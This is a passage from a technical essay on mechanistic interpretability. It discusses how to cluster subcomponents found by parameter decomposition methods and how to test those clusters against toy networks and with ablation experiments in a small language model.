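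Separating the two pieces takes text that needs only one of them, such as minified JavaScript, which has brackets but no indentation, or a nested list, which has indentation but few brackets. If we add 500 positions of each, each piece matters at 1,000 of the 11,000 positions, but they share only 500. The correlation falls to 0.45, and with 10,000 groups the pieces merge only if $\alpha$ is below about 6.6. In an ordinary sample of text, such cases may be too rare to have much effect. If we added only five positions of each, the correlation would still be 0.99. When we suspect a common cause, it therefore helps to seek out unusual text and give it extra weight.

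Real pieces will rarely coincide so perfectly, which makes the problem easier to detect. Suppose each piece matters at 80% of the code positions, independently of the other. Their correlation over the whole sample is 0.79, but within the code it is 0. If they belonged to one mechanism, they would tend to be absent from the same code positions. Calculating correlations separately for each kind of text therefore helps. This stops working if the category is as narrow as the trigger, because both pieces are active at every position in it, leaving no variation to compare.

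The "left angled brackets" cluster in the language model may be a real example. The graph for the angle-bracket prompt contains 17 value pieces at the opening bracket, eight in the second layer and nine in the third, and the cluster includes only three of them.

Some evidence suggests that the two layers have different functions. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the graph's attention output pieces from the full model, one layer at a time, at the position where the bracket should close. Removing the second-layer pieces lowered the probability of a closing angle bracket from 0.547 to 0.015, and the model's top prediction became the end of the text. Removing the third-layer pieces lowered it to 0.02, but the model still predicted a bracket of some kind, and the probability of a closing round bracket rose from 0.079 to 0.279. The third layer therefore seems to help specify which kind of bracket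 to close.

The experiment doesn't settle whether the cluster is wrong, because it removed all the relevant output pieces in a layer, and the cluster's three value pieces account for only part of what those output pieces carry. The second layer also feeds the third, so removing the second layer's pieces disrupts both layers. Intervening on the cluster's own members, separately and together, would help most.

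### Pieces with several partners

The description-length algorithm and spectral clustering with k-means both put every subcomponent in exactly one cluster. The second layer of the language model doesn't fit this scheme, because some query pieces work with more than one key piece. The query piece for "to be" and related verbs works with two key pieces, one for "it" and another that responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". A more general query piece works with one key piece to attend to recent tokens and with another to attend to punctuation, brackets and line breaks.

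The value pieces overlap as well. Bushnaq and colleagues list four value pieces that are especially likely to matter when either of the two verb-related key pieces matters. One of the four is also among those most associated with the punctuation key. A fifth value piece tends to matter with the "there" key but not with the "it" key.

A shared piece produces a lopsided overlap. Let $S$ matter at 2,000 positions, $A$ at half of them and $B$ at the other half. $S$ is always active when $A$ is, but $A$ is active only half the time that $S$ is. With a list of 10,000 groups, the description lengths are:

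| Grouping | Bits for naming groups | Cost of rank |
|---|---|---|
| $S$, $A$ and $B$ separate | 53,151 | $4{,}000\alpha$ |
| $S$ with $A$, $B$ separate | 39,863 | $5{,}000\alpha$ |
| All three together | 26,575 | $6{,}000\alpha$ |
| $S$ with $A$, and $S$ with $B$ | 26,575 | $4{,}000\alpha$ |

If each piece can belong to only one cluster, the shortest description puts all three together when $\alpha$ is below about 13.3 and keeps them all separate when it is higher, so no setting recovers the two mechanisms. Letting $S$ belong to both clusters gives the shortest description at every positive $\alpha$.

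If clusters overlap and we define each as the sum of its members, a shared subcomponent $S$ is counted twice, and the clusters no longer add up to the network's weights. Adding a component equal to $-S$ would correct the total, but the lookup table relied on the same trick, and random masks would expose it. It is better to treat clusters as lists that can share subcomponents, and count each subcomponent only once in the weights. It is then unclear whether removing a cluster should include removing its shared subcomponents. If we remove both $S$ and $A$, the mechanism that uses $S$ and $B$ will break too, but that doesn't mean the two mechanisms are the same.

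Unlimited overlap would also allow a kind of memorisation, in which every token position gets its own cluster containing exactly the subcomponents that matter there. For 65,536 positions, naming the right cluster takes 16 bits, while naming 205 subcomponents one by one takes about 2,720 bits. The memorised clusters would therefore score much better under the description-length formula, even though they would give no information about which subcomponents belong together.

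The formula allows this because it leaves out the bits needed to send the list of clusters. That omission is harmless when each subcomponent appears in the list only once, but not when subcomponents can appear thousands of times. Adding about 13.3 bits for each membership, enough to name one of 10,000 subcomponents, would remove the advantage. A memorised cluster with 205 members would then take about 2,720 bits to define, as much as it saves by replacing the individual names. In the example with $S$, the extra membership would add 13.3 bits but save at least 13,000 compared with the groupings that keep $B$ separate.

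Overlapping clusters would also need a different evaluation score, because the adjusted Rand index, which Mayner used to compare clusters with known mechanisms, assumes that each piece belongs to exactly one group.

### Pieces that are nearly always needed

The general query piece in the language model's second layer matters at 96.7% of token positions, and the piece paired with it for attending to recent tokens matters at 99.8%. There is good evidence that the two work together. In several heads, their contribution to the attention score is largest at short distances. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Removing other query pieces made no noticeable difference.

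Because both pieces are nearly constant, their correlation can't exceed about 0.24, even if the query piece is idle whenever the key piece is. The query piece's correlation with the punctuation key, which matters on 16% of tokens, can't exceed 0.08.

The description-length algorithm has the opposite problem. If two unrelated pieces are each active at 95% of positions, each will by chance be active at 95% of the positions where the other is active. With 10,000 groups, the algorithm merges them whenever $\alpha$ is below about 126. Pieces from all over the network could therefore end up in one cluster just because they are almost always active.

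Grouping components that are always active together is sometimes correct. In one of the SPD paper's toy networks, an identity matrix is split into two pieces that both matter on almost every input, and they do belong together. In another toy network, whose neurons are spread over two MLPs, Bushnaq and colleagues treat all the pieces on the output side of both MLPs as one large component. This seems reasonable for a network designed to spread its computations over both layers, but two independent matrices that were always in use would co-activate in the same way.

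It is sensible to set aside any piece that matters at more than, say, 90% of positions and cluster the rest. One can then attach these pieces to the clusters they work with, based on how much they contribute rather than whether they matter. For queries and keys, the contribution has to vary between the positions that compete for attention, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax.

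Clusters should probably exclude some constant pieces. One fourth-layer attention output piece in the angle-bracket graph acts like a bias. Removing all the other output pieces that the graph keeps in that layer lowers the probability of the closing bracket only from 0.547 to 0.498, but removing this one as well essentially destroys the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think this is because the piece sets the typical size of later activations, not because it does anything sophisticated with brackets. A cluster containing such a piece would appear essential to almost any behaviour, whatever its other members did.

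### Duplicates and backups

Redundancy is a harder problem because it can make the importances themselves misleading. Suppose two pieces, $P$ and $Q$, can each produce the same output alone, and having both adds nothing. If their masks are $m_P$ and $m_Q$, the output is

$$y=\min(1,\;m_P+m_Q)$$

Removing either piece leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Testing the pieces by removing one at a time would therefore make both look unimportant. SPD and VPD avoid this because their masks can scale down both pieces at once, so the predictor has to keep at least one of them, or part of each.

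The minimality loss affects which of these solutions training reaches. Giving each piece an importance of 0.5 guarantees the right output and adds $2\times0.5^p$ to the loss, whereas keeping one piece whole adds 1. VPD lowers $p$ from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the loss for sharing rises from 0.5 to about 1.5. Keeping one piece and treating the other as unimportant therefore eventually gives the lower loss, but it removes the co-activation that would have linked them.

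VPD's frequency penalty then favors alternating between $P$ and $Q$. If the predictor selects $P$ at all 100 positions where the job is needed, the penalty (before averaging over positions) is $100\log_2 101$, or about 666. If it selects $P$ at 50 of them and $Q$ at the other 50, the penalty is about 567. Two pieces with the same job would then never matter at the same position, and their correlation would be slightly below zero. They might even receive different labels if the predictor used one for questions and the other for statements. This follows from the loss terms, which don't show how often it happens in a trained network.

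A backup may also stay inactive until an earlier part of the network is missing, then compensate for it, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose the main piece normally adds 2 to the correct token's score, and the backup adds 1.4 only when the main piece is absent. Removing the main piece lowers the score by only 0.6, which understates its contribution by 70%. If the backup compensated perfectly, a decomposition could label the backup important and the main piece unimportant, and still pass every test with masks. A cluster built from those importances would omit the main piece and include the backup, which the intact network doesn't use for the job.

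Pieces with similar effects aren't necessarily redundant. In the angle-bracket example, one MLP output piece in the third layer and one in the fourth both strongly promote the closing bracket. Bushnaq and colleagues found that removing the fourth-layer piece lowers the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the third-layer piece lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the separate drops are 1.86 and 1.32, which add up to 3.19 before rounding, and the joint drop is 3.22. If either piece were a backup for the other, the joint drop would be clearly larger than the sum. On this prompt, the two pieces seem to make separate contributions that add up.

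A test can also make subcomponents look redundant by removing too much else. If we keep only the subcomponents in the angle-bracket graph and then remove those in the second-layer attention output, the probability of a closing bracket stays near 1. But if we instead apply adversarial masks to the supposedly unneeded subcomponents outside the graph, removing the same attention output subcomponents lowers the probability to 0.021, close to the 0.015 that results from removing them from the full model. The stripped-down network probably still predicts the bracket because it lacks many of the subcomponents that would promote other predictions.

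To find duplicates, one could look for pairs of subcomponents that have similar sources and effects but rarely matter at the same position. One could then fix the importance of one at zero and retrain the importances, keeping the subcomponents themselves frozen. If the other becomes important where the first used to matter, the two are probably interchangeable at those positions, and their lack of co-activation is no reason to put them in different clusters.

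## Trials on networks whose mechanisms are known

One way to test a clustering method is to decompose a small network whose mechanisms are known, cluster the components and compare the clusters with those mechanisms.

A failure on such a network is strong evidence against a method, because a language model is unlikely to be easier. A pass is weaker evidence in its favor, because toy networks tend to have cleanly separated mechanisms, each with its own trigger, and a method can pass without having to handle shared triggers or duplicates. Researchers can also adjust the settings until the expected answer appears, which they can't do for a language model. The test also depends on the expected answer being right, which turned out to be doubtful for one widely used toy network.

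### A hidden identity matrix

One of the toy networks in the SPD paper takes in five numbers, squeezes them into two and tries to recover all five:

$$\hat x=\text{ReLU}(W^\top I\,W x+b)$$

$W$ has one column for each of the five inputs, and each input is zero 95% of the time. $I$ is the two-by-two identity matrix, which changes nothing, but a decomposition must still account for its weights. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore expected five pieces of $W$, each needed only when its own input is present, and two pieces of $I$, needed on almost every input.

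SPD found exactly these seven. It had 20 subcomponents available for $W$, but 15 shrank to almost nothing. The other five pointed in the same directions as the columns (cosine similarity 1.000) and had nearly the same lengths (ratio 0.992). SPD also succeeded on a version with 40 inputs and ten hidden dimensions. APD had failed on the network with the identity matrix.

The two identity pieces should form one cluster, but they may not matter on exactly the same inputs. An identity matrix can be split in many ways, and the minimality loss favours one in which the first piece alone is enough for one of the five inputs and the second alone is enough for another. With one input on at a time, each piece would then matter on four inputs, and they would share only three. An algorithm that requires near-total overlap would put them in separate clusters.

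### One task spread over several layers

The cross-layer trials use a network that must compute $x_i+\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of about a hundred inputs. Each input is zero 99% of the time and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix $W_E$ maps each input to its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. The network carries the inputs through to its output, so its MLPs, which have half as many neurons as there are functions, only have to compute the ReLU terms.

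| | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 100 | 102 |
| Neurons per layer | 25 | 17 |
| Expected component for each function | Two pieces, one from each layer's input matrix | Three pieces, one from each layer's input matrix |
| Expected shared component | 50 output pieces, over both layers | 51 output pieces, over all three layers |
| Total | 250 pieces in 101 components | 357 pieces in 103 components |

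Bushnaq and colleagues set one input at a time to 0.75 and plotted the importances to see which pieces were active together. Each input activated its own piece in every layer's input matrix, and the output pieces were active whichever input was on. SPD thus found the expected groups, whereas APD had struggled with networks deeper than two layers. But SPD's results depended on the random seed, possibly because of unlucky starting values. In the two-layer network, the pieces also used their neurons slightly more strongly than the original network did, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't understand why.

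Bushnaq and colleagues identified the groups in these plots by eye, so the trial tested the components but not a method for grouping them. Using one input at a time also makes the groups easy to see, because all the components that respond to that input activate together.

The algorithm could cluster the two-layer network wrongly even if the importances were ideal, with each function's two pieces always mattering together, on 1% of inputs. Under the description-length formula, joining two unrelated functions would shorten the description if $\alpha$ were below about 0.6. Above that, the algorithm's random choice of merges could still produce a few wrong clusters. Running the algorithm on these networks would be an easy first test.

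### One output component or a hundred?

The disagreement about the right answer concerns the one-layer version, which has 100 functions and all 50 neurons in a single MLP. Braun and colleagues applied APD to it and found one component for each function, 100 in total, each containing part of the input and output matrices. They counted this as recovering the network's true mechanisms.

Braun and colleagues tested the components causally by switching off half of them. The output hardly changed when the component for the active input stayed on, but the error rose sharply when that component was switched off. Some components also computed part of a second function, which the researchers attributed to imperfect settings.

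SPD gave the same result as APD for the input matrix but not for the output matrix. It split the output matrix into 50 pieces that mattered together on nearly every input, which makes them a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they originally thought either result was possible. They now believe the APD result was wrong and attribute the error to the setting that fixes how many components may be active on an average input.

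Braun and colleagues had set the average number of active components to 1.28, reasoning that one input is active on average and each active input needs one component. With a separate output component, the same reasoning gives about 1.63, because that component is also needed whenever at least one input is active, which is 63% of the time. The lower setting therefore made it hard to find the solution with a separate output component that SPD later found.

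A simple algebraic argument also supports SPD. Each of the 100 inputs produces a pattern of activity over the 50 neurons. For an output piece to be irrelevant to every function but one, its reading direction $V$ would have to be at right angles to the other 99 patterns. Those patterns normally span all 50 dimensions, so the only such $V$ is zero and a clean split into 100 pieces is impossible.

An approximate split by function is still possible, and with one input on, it needs only two pieces, while the rank-50 answer needs 51. When Bushnaq and colleagues raised the penalty on importance, SPD broke the output matrix into roughly one piece per function. They reject that result because the importances fell far below 1 and the reconstruction error rose. SPD can therefore return either answer, depending on how much error one accepts in exchange for fewer pieces.

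I think the rank-50 answer is better, but the episode shows how little the researchers knew about this network. Gradient descent had produced its weights, and they knew only its task in advance. Their list of true mechanisms was a guess about how the network would perform that task, and they revised it when a newer method gave a different answer. A trial can't independently check a method if researchers use the method's output to help decide what counts as correct.

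Researchers disagree less about the input matrix and still use it for validation. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed only what this network does with three chosen inputs. They recovered exactly three input pieces, in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500.

### Does SPD always return a basis or the whole matrix?

In these results, SPD split a matrix by input only where the inputs were linearly independent, with five inputs in five dimensions or 100 in 1,000. Where there were more inputs than dimensions, as in the identity matrix and the output matrix, it returned the whole linear map. If those were the only two possible outcomes, SPD would be of little use for studying how a network handles many features in few dimensions.

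The reply to this objection is that the outcome depends on what comes after the matrix. For example, suppose three inputs point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and a matrix has three rows, each aligned with one input. On the first input, the matrix produces (1, −0.5, −0.5). If a ReLU follows, the result is (1, 0, 0), and scaling down the second or third row makes no difference. The matrix therefore splits into three independent pieces, although its rank is two. Without the ReLU, removing the second row changes the second output from −0.5 to 0, so that row matters on the first input too.

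SPD can therefore split a matrix into more pieces than its rank, at least in principle, but none of these toy networks demonstrates this for inputs that outnumber their dimensions. The language model doesn't settle the question either, because its 24 matrices average about 416 live subcomponents each, and each matrix can have a rank of up to 768. VPD did find separate pieces in the language model's MLP output matrices, including the two that promote a closing angle bracket. This eases the concern that SPD-like methods might always leave an MLP's output matrix whole because no ReLU follows it directly.

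The successes on input matrices are less impressive for the same reason. When the inputs are linearly independent and mostly zero, one can split any first-layer input matrix by input, whatever the network has learned, so a network with random weights would probably give the same 100 pieces. Decomposing an untrained copy would show how much of the result comes from the inputs alone and, in the deeper networks, whether the cross-layer groups depend on training.

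### Does the network compute in superposition?

The one-layer network seems to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, which is why it looked like a good model of computation in superposition. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, argue that it gets its good score in another way. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not quite at right angles, so each input leaks slightly into the others' outputs, typically by about 3%. The MLP is therefore trained on a slightly different task:

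$$y=\text{ReLU}(x)+Mx,\qquad M=I-W_E^\top W_E$$

A network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average loss of 0.0833 per function. Bhagat and colleagues found that the trained network beats this on sparse inputs only when $M$ is present. The advantage grows with the size of $M$, up to a point. When they removed $M$ from a network trained with it and continued training, the loss immediately returned to the level of the simple solution. They couldn't fully work out what the network does.

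This matters because language models are likely to involve superposition, which is the hard case. Braun and colleagues had suspected that their network might be doing something different, and chose the name "compressed computation" for that reason. The deeper networks use the same embedding, so the objection probably applies to them too, although the experiments covered only one layer. The SPD results still show that the method can separate inputs and link pieces across layers when those pieces respond to the same input, but they are poor evidence that it can separate circuits in superposition.

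*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) provides a better test network. The paper removes the route that carries the inputs past the MLP and trains on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. The fourth power penalizes large errors more. For example, errors of 0 and 2 have a smaller sum of squares than two errors of 1.5 (4 against 4.5), but a larger sum of fourth powers (16 against about 10). The network computed only half of the functions when trained on squared error, but computed all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power.

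Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how it does so. Each input switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 inputs. The output matrix mostly just reverses the input matrix. To check this, they moved one input's activity onto another input's neurons, and the network's largest output switched to the second input in every case they tried. They found this mechanism without using a decomposition method, and they plan to test APD and SPD on the network. However, the network has only one hidden layer, so it can't be used to test clusters that span several.

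### Building the mechanisms in

Braun and colleagues set the weights of a two-layer network by hand, so its mechanisms are known with more certainty. The network approximates four wave-like functions of one number. Each function has its own on-off input and its own ten neurons, typically scattered over both layers. APD mostly assigned one function to each component, though some weights ended up in the wrong component. Braun and colleagues describe the example as cherry-picked from many runs, and small changes in the settings gave very different results. The SPD paper doesn't include this network. The network would be a useful cross-layer trial for a clustering algorithm, although an easy one because no two functions share a neuron.

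A tool called Tracr compiles short programs directly into transformer weights. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue in *InterpBench* that the resulting networks are unrealistic, with mostly zero weights and no superposition. They therefore trained 86 more natural transformers, each to contain a given circuit. Most of the circuits come from Tracr programs, and one is from earlier research on how GPT-2 identifies which person a sentence refers to.

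During training, the network runs on one input while one of its parts receives the activations it would have on another input. The output should change as the program predicts if that part belongs to the planned circuit, and stay the same if it lies outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues added the second requirement; without it, parts outside the circuit affected the output.

Nobody appears to have published a parameter decomposition of a Tracr or InterpBench network by October 2026. The closest work is on the toy induction network, where Christensen and Smith recovered the two expected steps, but that network learned its weights. The InterpBench networks would also need changes before they could test clustering, because each contains only one circuit and so has no second mechanism to separate it from. The answer key also lists whole attention heads and MLPs, which are much coarser than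 subcomponents.

Gupta and colleagues found that parts outside the circuit affect the output when set to zero, but not when set to their average activation. These parts may supply a constant that the rest of the network relies on. SPD and VPD scale weights towards zero, so they could correctly mark these parts as important and still disagree with the answer key.

Researchers can also plant a mechanism in a real language model. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest inserting an identity matrix at some layer and checking whether the decomposition recovers it as one high-rank component. In the 67-million-parameter model, which uses 768 dimensions, the identity matrix would take 768 pieces, nearly all of them constantly used. A clustering algorithm should group these pieces and exclude the model's other constantly used ones, and the description-length algorithm might well fail to do that. Bushnaq and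 colleagues propose the identity matrix for choosing settings, so a fair trial would need another planted mechanism that wasn't used to choose them.

### Scoring the clusters

The adjusted Rand index compares two groupings by looking at every pair of pieces. Let $A$ be the number of pairs that the true grouping puts together, $B$ the number that the proposed grouping puts together, and $T$ the number that both put together. With $n$ pieces,

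$$\text{ARI}=\frac{T-E}{\tfrac12(A+B)-E},\qquad E=\frac{AB}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $E$ is the value of $T$ to expect by chance.

Suppose six pieces form three true pairs, $a_1a_2$, $b_1b_2$ and $c_1c_2$. An algorithm finds the first pair, but puts $c_1$ with the two $b$ pieces and leaves $c_2$ alone. Then $A=3$, $B=4$ and $T=2$. Six pieces give 15 possible pairs, so $E=0.8$ and the index is 1.2/2.7, or 0.44. The two groupings agree on 12 of the 15 pairs, but 10 of those 12 are pairs that both groupings keep apart. The adjustment corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

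The index has a serious weakness when the true groups differ in size. In the two-layer network, 1,225 of the 1,325 true pairs come from the 50 output pieces, and each of the 100 functions contributes only one.

| Proposed grouping | Functions found | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| Output pieces together, every function's pieces separate | 0 of 100 | 0.96 |
| Every function correct, output pieces split by layer | 100 of 100 | 0.68 |
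| Every function correct, output pieces all separate | 100 of 100 | 0.14 |

The first grouping misses every function that spans both layers but still gets an excellent score. In this network, a grouping could miss 25 of the 100 functions and score 0.99, which is the score Mayner reported for co-activation on toy networks. Researchers should therefore also report how many true mechanisms match a cluster exactly and, for each of the others, how well the best cluster overlaps with it.

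A trial should include decoys, which are arrangements that a clustering algorithm is likely to group incorrectly. The hand-built network is a convenient place for them. For example, one could connect two of its functions to the same on-off input but give them separate outputs.

| Decoy | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Two separate functions with one trigger | Joining pieces because they are active together |
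| One step that two functions share | Forcing a shared piece into a single cluster |
| Two interchangeable copies of a function | Separating pieces that do the same job |
| Several rare functions that never occur together | Merging rare pieces to shorten the list |
| Two unrelated matrices that every input uses | Joining everything in constant use |
| An untrained copy of the network | Mistaking the structure of the inputs for something the network learned |

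Scoring each decoy separately is best, because an average could hide that an algorithm mistakes the same decoy for a real mechanism every time.

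## Testing clusters by intervention and by repetition

Researchers don't know a language model's true mechanisms, so they can't check clusters against them as they can in toy networks. The main alternative is to change a cluster and see whether the network responds as the cluster's description implies. It also helps to repeat the decomposition with a different random seed and check whether a similar cluster appears.

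Suppose an algorithm has proposed a cluster $K$ with members in several layers, and someone has described what it does. The tests below start with the one that takes the least work. The last column gives the closest published test on subcomponents, as of October 2026.

| Test | Result that supports the cluster | Closest published test |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cluster | The behaviour gets worse and little else changes | Single pieces, and all of a graph's output pieces in one layer |
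| Keep only the cluster and what it needs | The behaviour survives and responds to further removals as it does in the full network | Sets of pieces selected for one prediction |
| Compare with matched random groups | The cluster matters more than nearly all of them | None (only on circuits of larger parts) |
| Remove members separately and together | The separate effects don't just add up | One pair of pieces |
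| Cut the early members' influence on the late ones | The behaviour gets worse | None |
| Repeat on text of another kind | The results hold | Single pieces and small sets |
| Predict the result of an edit | The forecast is right | One piece, without a numerical forecast |

Nobody seems to have published any of these tests on an individual cluster of subcomponents. Mayner measured how much damage whole clusterings did to a model's predictions, but we can't tell from this which clusters are good. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* leaves causal tests to later work.

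### Removing the cluster

To remove a cluster, we subtract its sum $\theta_K$ from the weights and leave every other piece unchanged. Predictions should get worse on prompts that require the cluster's job. They should hardly change on other prompts, even if we only partly scale down the cluster. Both sets of prompts should come from texts that were not used in the clustering.

Christensen and Smith ran a test like this on individual subcomponents of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. They decomposed the model using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The model predicts the last word of both correctly. The two sentences activated 96 subcomponents. Three of these, all in the first layer's MLP, each looked specific to one athlete. Two were active only on the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one only on "Woods".

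Christensen and Smith didn't subtract these pieces from the model. They took the unit-length versions $\hat u_k$ and $\hat v_k$ of each piece's two vectors and removed everything the original matrix does along them:

$$W\leftarrow W-\sum_{k=1}^{r}(\hat u_k^\top W\hat v_k)\,\hat u_k\hat v_k^\top$$

The term in brackets measures how strongly the matrix turns $\hat v_k$ into $\hat u_k$. If the learned piece contributes 2 units of this strength and the other pieces together contribute 1, subtracting the learned piece leaves 1 unit, while the formula removes all 3.

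This choice helps when the dataset is so small, because a decomposition fitted to two sentences can write new computation into weights that those sentences don't use. Christensen and Smith reduced this problem with extra loss terms. If one of the three pieces had been invented in this way, suppressing its directions in the original matrix would probably have done little. The formula suits a large cluster less well, because it removes the shared part of overlapping directions more than once. Subtracting the learned pieces avoids this.

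Suppressing the directions for one athlete made the model much less likely to output that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other sentence. For Bryant, the largest drop required suppressing one direction for each name. The model still output "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected recall of the sport from the athlete but not of the athlete from the sport. Christensen and Smith also tested suppression on 100 other facts written by GPT-5 and report that it left unrelated examples largely unaffected.

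This is good evidence that the directions are specific, but it doesn't show exactly what they do. The other facts include the location of the Taj Mahal and Serena Williams's profession. Testing whether the Bryant directions carry only his sport or everything the model knows about him would require prompts about his team or birthplace. Prompts about other basketball players would show whether the directions carry basketball in general. The two Bryant pieces would make an interesting cluster, but an algorithm that compares importances position by position would not find it.

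Removing a component can have a large effect even if that component doesn't carry out the mechanism being tested. When Christensen and Smith set the entire output of the first layer's MLP to zero, the probability of the right sport fell to zero. They warn that this doesn't show the fact is stored there, because losing that layer breaks the model. Measuring the damage on unrelated text guards against this mistake. Christensen and Smith also found that they could zero out the layer where editing the fact worked best without losing the fact, so a successful edit doesn't prove where a mechanism is.

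### What to put in place of the removed part

Results can also depend on how a part is removed. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that small changes in the ablation method could greatly change the faithfulness scores of published circuits. These changes include replacing an activation with its average instead of its value on another input, and whether this is done at every token position.

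Bushnaq and colleagues point out that ablating weights avoids having to choose a replacement activation. However, scaling a piece to zero has the same effect as replacing its activation $a_c=V_c^\top\varphi$ with zero, which is still a choice and may be far from any value the activation normally takes. This can be misleading, as it is for the fourth-layer piece that acts like a bias in the angle-bracket example.

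It is sensible to remove the cluster twice, once by setting each member's activation to zero and once by setting it to that member's average. If the behaviour fails only with zero, the cluster mainly supplies a constant. Researchers should also say whether they removed the cluster at every position or only where it is important. Removing a general-purpose component everywhere may disturb the computation at earlier tokens, and attention can carry those disturbances to the prediction.

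### Keeping only what the cluster needs

A cluster $K$ can't run by itself, because it relies on other components to supply its inputs and use its outputs. We therefore need a base set $B$, which we can get by taking a similar prompt that doesn't require the function attributed to $K$ and keeping the components that matter there. This is one way to choose $B$. We then compare the network running on $B$ alone with the network running on $B$ and $K$ together. If $K$ performs that function, adding it should restore the behaviour.

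The graphs for the prince and princess prompts allow a rough version of this test. On the princess prompt, the six pieces selected for "her" are enough for the model to predict "her". When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only the six pieces selected for "his" on the prince prompt, the model predicted "his". The pieces that carry gender information on the prince prompt are less specific and also respond in female contexts. Bushnaq and colleagues take this to suggest that "his" is the default and that the princess pieces override it.

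The six princess pieces also transfer to another prompt, "The lady lost her crown". When the network runs on those pieces alone, it gives "her" a probability of 0.895. When random masks let the other pieces back in by varying amounts, the probability falls to 0.275, compared with 0.969 on the original princess prompt. Keeping only the selected pieces therefore hides most of the difference between the two prompts.

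A kept set can also perform the task too well. The six princess pieces make "her" more likely than the full model does, because they leave out the pieces that suppress other predictions. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), has separate scores for how well a circuit performs the task and how closely it matches the full model. The second score is the right one for a cluster.

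*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes another check, called completeness. We remove the same random parts from the kept set and the full network, then compare how the two respond. If they respond differently, the kept set is missing something the full network uses. The angle-bracket graph failed a similar check under simple masks, when removing its second-layer attention output pieces hurt only the full network.

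### Matched random groups

Removing almost any active part of a network does some damage, so we need to compare the damage from removing a cluster with the damage from removing a group of parts with no special connection. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test and applied it to six published circuits. It also included three strict tests. An induction circuit in a toy transformer passed two of them, one requiring every part of the circuit to be necessary and one requiring the rest of the network to carry no trace of the behaviour. A circuit for completing code documentation, also from a toy model, passed only the first of these two.

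The looser test compares a circuit with random circuits of various sizes. The circuits for identifying a person in a sentence and for comparing numbers were both significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. The two toy circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of the model. The 90% comparison is much stricter. If a circuit has exactly the parts a behaviour needs, a random circuit should do as well only when it contains all of them. For a circuit with ten parts, the chance of that is about 35% if the random circuit contains 90% of the model, and about 6 in a million if it contains 30%.

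*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) used random circuits of the same size as the tested circuit, drawn from all the model's nodes, as a baseline. Outperforming these is even easier, since most contain nothing relevant to the task.

A fair random group to compare with a cluster has the same number of subcomponents from each matrix, and each subcomponent matters about as often as the one it replaces. Matching the number from each matrix also matches the layers and, if we count ranks as the description-length algorithm does, the total rank. The comparison is fairer still if the subcomponents' typical contributions match in size, because a large subcomponent can do more damage than a small one that matters equally often.

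Some matrices have too few pieces to provide a closely matched comparison. The second layer's query matrix has only 15 live pieces, compared with 226 in its value matrix. This weakens Bushnaq and colleagues' comparison of the query piece for recent tokens with the other query pieces. That piece is the largest and most frequently important in its matrix, so none of the others was a close match.

Matching groups for frequency still makes the comparison unfair, because clustering algorithms choose pieces that matter together. If a cluster has four pieces that matter at the same 2% of positions, all four are in use at those positions. Four independently chosen pieces of the same frequency would have an average of only 0.08 pieces in use there. The cluster would easily beat such groups even if its members did four unrelated jobs.

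A stricter comparison would use pieces that matter at the same test positions but belong to other clusters. The angle-bracket graph has enough of them. Besides the three value pieces in the "left angled brackets" cluster, it has seven other value pieces at the opening bracket in each of the second and third layers. These form $7\times21=147$ groups with the same make-up as the cluster, one piece from the second layer and two from the third. One could remove each group in turn and see whether the effect of removing the cluster's three pieces stands out.

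If the cluster does more damage than each of $m$ random groups, the p-value is $1/(m+1)$, so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 groups. If a thousand useless clusters are tested at that level, about 50 should pass by chance. A stricter threshold, which requires more random groups, reduces the number of false passes.

### Do the members work together?

A group can survive all these comparisons because its members are important individually. To test whether they belong together, divide the cluster into its early members $E$ and late members $L$. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which a removal lowers the score for the right answer. The interaction is

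$$I=\Delta(E\cup L)-\Delta(E)-\Delta(L)$$

If the late members depend on something the early ones supply, removing either group does much of the damage that removing both would, and $I$ is negative. $I$ is also negative if the network needs both groups together, as when a query and a key jointly direct attention. If either group can replace the other, $I$ is positive. If they contribute independently, $I$ is about zero.

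The choice of score matters a great deal here. The two MLP output pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues removed in the angle-bracket example have effects that roughly add up in log-odds, but the same four probabilities give different answers on other scales:

| Score | Fourth-layer piece removed | Third-layer piece removed | Sum of the two | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
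| Log-probability | 1.24 | 0.81 | 2.05 | 2.48 | +0.42 |
| Log-odds | 1.86 | 1.32 | 3.19 | 3.22 | +0.03 |

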